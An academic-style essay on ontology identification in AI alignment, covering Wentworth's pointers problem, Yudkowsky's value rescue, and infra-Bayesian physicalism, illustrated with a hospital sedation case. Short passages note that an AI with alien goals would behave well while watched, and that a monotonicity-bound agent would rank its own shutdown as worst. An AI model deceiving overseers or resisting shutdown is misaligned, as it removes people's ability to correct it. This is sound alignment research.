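In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what people's values refer to. He represents a person as an ideal agent with a causal model and a utility function. Most of the utility function's inputs are latent variables, because people care about trees and other people rather than the light that reaches their eyes. People also care about things they will never think about. For example, if utility is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ) and a decision affects only X₃, the agent only has to compare values of f(X₃),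 but the other terms are still part of its utility function.

The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. People want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, so an AI shouldn't just raise people's estimates of how happy others are. But a person may also want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it's unclear what the AI should do. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly, but the person's latents may be undefined in a better model.

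Asking people what they want may not avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person gives low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, but doesn't notice the killings that never reached the news. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Photographs of peacefully sedated patients might similarly mislead the staff on the ward.

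If people are instead asked to rank actions, they have to predict the results, and some actions may not fit their model, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their behavior depends on their estimates and can't show how they value things their choices never affect. Even in hindsight, people can't always tell whether they got what they wanted. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft may never find out whether it was left off.

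(In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separates several related problems that readers had confused with Wentworth's.)

A review of *The Pointers Problem* suggests treating a person's model as a starting point for learning. The agent begins with a rough model that leaves much open, and defines its utility function on that model's states. Each more detailed hypothesis must come with an interpretation map back to the rough model that respects how states change. The utility function is then pulled back along this map, so each detailed state gets the utility of the rough state it maps to. The agent therefore always has a utility function while it learns which hypothesis is right.

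In the sedative case, the agent can have two hypotheses that describe the same physical events but use different interpretation maps. They predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weight. If the first map has weight p, sedation is worth 0.99p, so whether the agent sedates depends on its starting weights. The review leaves open what such an agent can be expected to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable.

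The agent in this proposal also always keeps its old ontology and has to interpret every new discovery in those terms. This prevents an ontological crisis in the formal sense. Its utility function always applies, but may no longer match what its builders had in mind.

### When the thing valued doesn't exist

Suppose the staff believe that each patient has a self, an indivisible thing that either survives or doesn't, and they want it to survive. The new model contains cells, memories and habits, which all change gradually, but nothing indivisible. If a new treatment cures a fatal illness but erases most of the patient's memories, the staff have to decide whether the treatment saves the patient.

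The staff could drop the value they place on selves surviving and judge the treatment only by the comfort of whoever wakes up. A defender could argue that the staff wanted selves to survive if there were any, just as someone who wants ghosts to be happy loses nothing on learning that there are none. As with the four humours, this works only if the staff's other values, such as comfort, don't depend on the one they drop.

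Dropping a value would not necessarily make an AI harmless, even though an agent with nothing left to achieve might seem to have no reason to act. Suppose the agent still thinks there is a one in a million chance that selves exist. If all its other outcomes are equally good, that chance determines its whole ranking of actions, because scaling every difference in utility by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The agent might gather as many resources as it can in case they turn out to be useful. Even if it had no preferences left, some part of its program that still had a goal, such as the part that manages its memory, might end up controlling what it does.

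A second option is to find the nearest substitute. One reader of Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* asks whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none. In the patient's case, the staff could identify the self with the patient's memories or with the living body. The treatment destroys the patient by the first standard but saves them by the second, so someone has to choose how to measure nearness. Under de Blanc's method, the nearest substitute is whatever best reproduces the old model's predictions, which may not be what made the self worth caring about.

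For an AI, a slightly wrong substitute may be more dangerous than a wildly wrong one, because its overseers are less likely to notice. The difference may be small for a capable system, though, because an AI with completely alien goals would also have reason to behave well while people were watching.

The third option is to rebuild the value from the reasons for it. In *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered motion. They might despair that the universe contains only moving particles. He thinks they should value the motion as they valued the warmth, because the bath water is as warm as it ever was. His default rule is that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value what it consists of in the same way.

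The rule is harder to follow if the old value was based on a mistake. Suppose these people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had a moral theory that caloric made warmth good. The nearest thing to caloric might be electricity, but few of them would want to value electricity instead. Yudkowsky suggests that they go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory, and apply those feelings to what they now know. He makes a similar suggestion for someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.

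The staff can ask why they wanted selves to survive. If it was because patients have plans and people who love them, then much of what mattered was memory and character, which can survive in part. The treatment is then a serious loss but better than death, a conclusion the staff couldn't reach if they replaced selves with something that must survive entirely or not at all.

Going back to the reasons has difficulties too. Some values are innate, so there is no earlier feeling to return to. Others rest on explicit theories that people would be sorry to lose. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology helped inspire opposition to slavery. An AI that discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief that all people have rights, but one that kept every explicit theory it could save would also keep many incoherent or cruel ones.

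Sometimes one old concept turns out to cover two different things. Yudkowsky gives the example of valuing "heat" in both fireplaces and chili peppers. Someone who learns that the two kinds of heat are physically unrelated might value both, or change their mind about one of them. The staff face a similar choice with sedation, between freedom from pain and pleasant experience.

The demand for consistency doesn't settle which option to choose. If one person has stopped caring about warmth and another values moving particles, neither wishes to change. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore aimed at people who are still confused, and it relies on most of them preferring not to end up caring about nothing. This seems convincing for heat, but Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose examples with a fairly obvious resolution, and offers a scenario in which its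 author doesn't know what he would want.

### Valuing computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes that an agent should value the computations the universe runs, not physical objects or states. This is meant to avoid repeated translation, because the list of possible computations stays the same when the agent changes its theory of physics, for example by replacing atoms with quantum fields.

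A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ, the set of all computational universes, and Φ, the set of possible physical histories. One example is the belief that whatever a program outputs will appear on a certain screen. Each computational universe assigns an output to every program on a finite list. Φ can differ between hypotheses.

To find out whether the universe runs a program, we compare the hypothesis's predictions about physics if the program outputs 0 with its predictions if it outputs 1. If the predictions are the same, nothing in the hypothesis shows that the program is running. If they have no outcome in common, the program is certainly running. Suppose a toy universe consists of one lamp, which is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The total variation distance between the predictions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is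 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is then at most 0.3.

The comparison makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the output. The agent therefore represents its beliefs by a set of probability distributions, without ranking them by likelihood, and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the method. With a single ordinary probability distribution, the method would count nearly every program as always running.

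An operation called the bridge transform applies this comparison to a whole hypothesis. It adds a set α of computational universes that the physical facts do not rule out. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. The agent's loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) depends on α and on the true outputs, but not on Φ. Two hypotheses with completely different physics therefore lead to beliefs about the same things, and the same loss function applies to both.

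Kosoy and Appel considered including in each hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed ontology of valued things, which is in effect a pull-back. They rejected this because such a map makes strange laws easy to state. The law "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles" is short in terms of paperclips but extremely long in terms of particles. An agent that favors simple hypotheses would assign it far too much probability.

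Someone still has to express the original values as computations. To value diamonds, Kosoy and Appel first pick a theory of physics in which diamonds are well defined. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. They could define diamonds by classical chemistry or by quantum mechanics, and the two definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others. They call the choice a matter of definition. Theories of physics that involve chance are still an open problem for this method.

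They think human values could be handled like diamonds, by using the theory of people implicit in our brains. But for the ward, the staff would have to say which program amounts to a person being comfortable. One program might check only for pain, and another might also check that the person is experiencing something. The two would give the same answer for every patient who was awake, so the staff would face the question about sedation again before the agent had even started. The framework replaces a series of translations with one, which is still hard. In a comment on the post, Kosoy says that the framework solves ontology identification by asserting that computations are the correct ontology, and that moving values into it from other ontologies takes further work.

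Infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts what an agent can value. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the number of identical copies of a computation isn't well defined. Two servers running the same program may look like two copies, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as two. Real patients differ enough for the staff to add up their comfort. But if a hospital simulated a thousand patients with exactly the same experiences, an agent of this kind couldn't value the thousand more than it would value one.

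### The monotonicity problem

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal an unnoticed computation. Since the agent prepares for the worst, its loss function must obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. An agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green one must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best.

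Suppose the staff assign a loss of 10 to a patient being in agony and 5 to the patient being unconscious. If the program for agony might always be running unseen, the worst case after sedation is also 10, so the agent is indifferent between sedating the patient and doing nothing. More generally, it must rank the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome. If it cares only about its own experience, it must rank its own death as the worst outcome, which is a bad property in a machine that people may need to switch off.

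Kosoy and Appel discuss four responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory would need an extension to describe their values. The formalism may be wrong. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over agony might reflect a belief in some chance of an afterlife. Finally, we could accept the principle despite its strangeness. They also argue that an AI with this flaw would usually act well, since it would go wrong mainly when the only choices were the destruction of everything and something even worse. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent that cared about a single patient, such as the one in agony, would face such a choice on an ordinary ward.

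Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits the mathematics to Kosoy, removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. This transform starts from the possibilities that the original transform allows and in which physics reveals as little about computations as the hypothesis permits. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program isn't running. Once the staff know that sedation has stopped the program for agony, sedation has a loss of 5 and the agent prefers it.

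The new transform gives up refinement, the property that making a hypothesis more precise should never add possibilities. Ogren describes a universe with one physical state and one computation with two possible results. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the computation isn't running. If it becomes certain of the result, it concludes that the computation is running, which it had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining hole in the framework, so we don't yet know whether Kosoy and Appel were right.

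### Questions of proof and questions of value

Some of the remaining questions are mathematical, such as whether an agent with the conservative transform can learn and whether two candidate maps ever recommend different actions. For a ward with finitely many possible states, a computer could list every state on which the maps disagree, including those with sedated patients, before anyone had prescribed the drug. Some other questions are factual, such as whether sedated patients feel anything.

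Even a complete theory of the nervous system wouldn't settle the value of u, which is how much a painless but unconscious day is worth. Nor would it settle whether a patient without memories has survived, or which program should count as comfort. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader objects that choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm is premature. That objection seems too strong for the corridor, where most people would agree on the answer, but about right for questions about the self.

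If the staff use a rule for handling uncertainty to make the choice, they still have to choose the rule. If they give the first map a weight of 0.9 and take the average, sedation is worth 0.891 and they should use it on everyone, but if they plan for the worst case, it is worth 0 and they should never use it.

An AI acting for the staff could first ask which map they favor. Suppose it gives each map a weight of 0.5. Without asking, its best action is ordinary treatment, worth 0.81. If it asks, it can sedate when the staff favor the first map and give ordinary treatment when they favor the second, which is worth 0.90 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces this value by less than 0.09.

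The staff may not know their answer until they see what it leads to. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the future that each interpretation of people's values would produce and reject any future that horrifies them. He also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have rejected our world because we think so little of a glorious death in battle.
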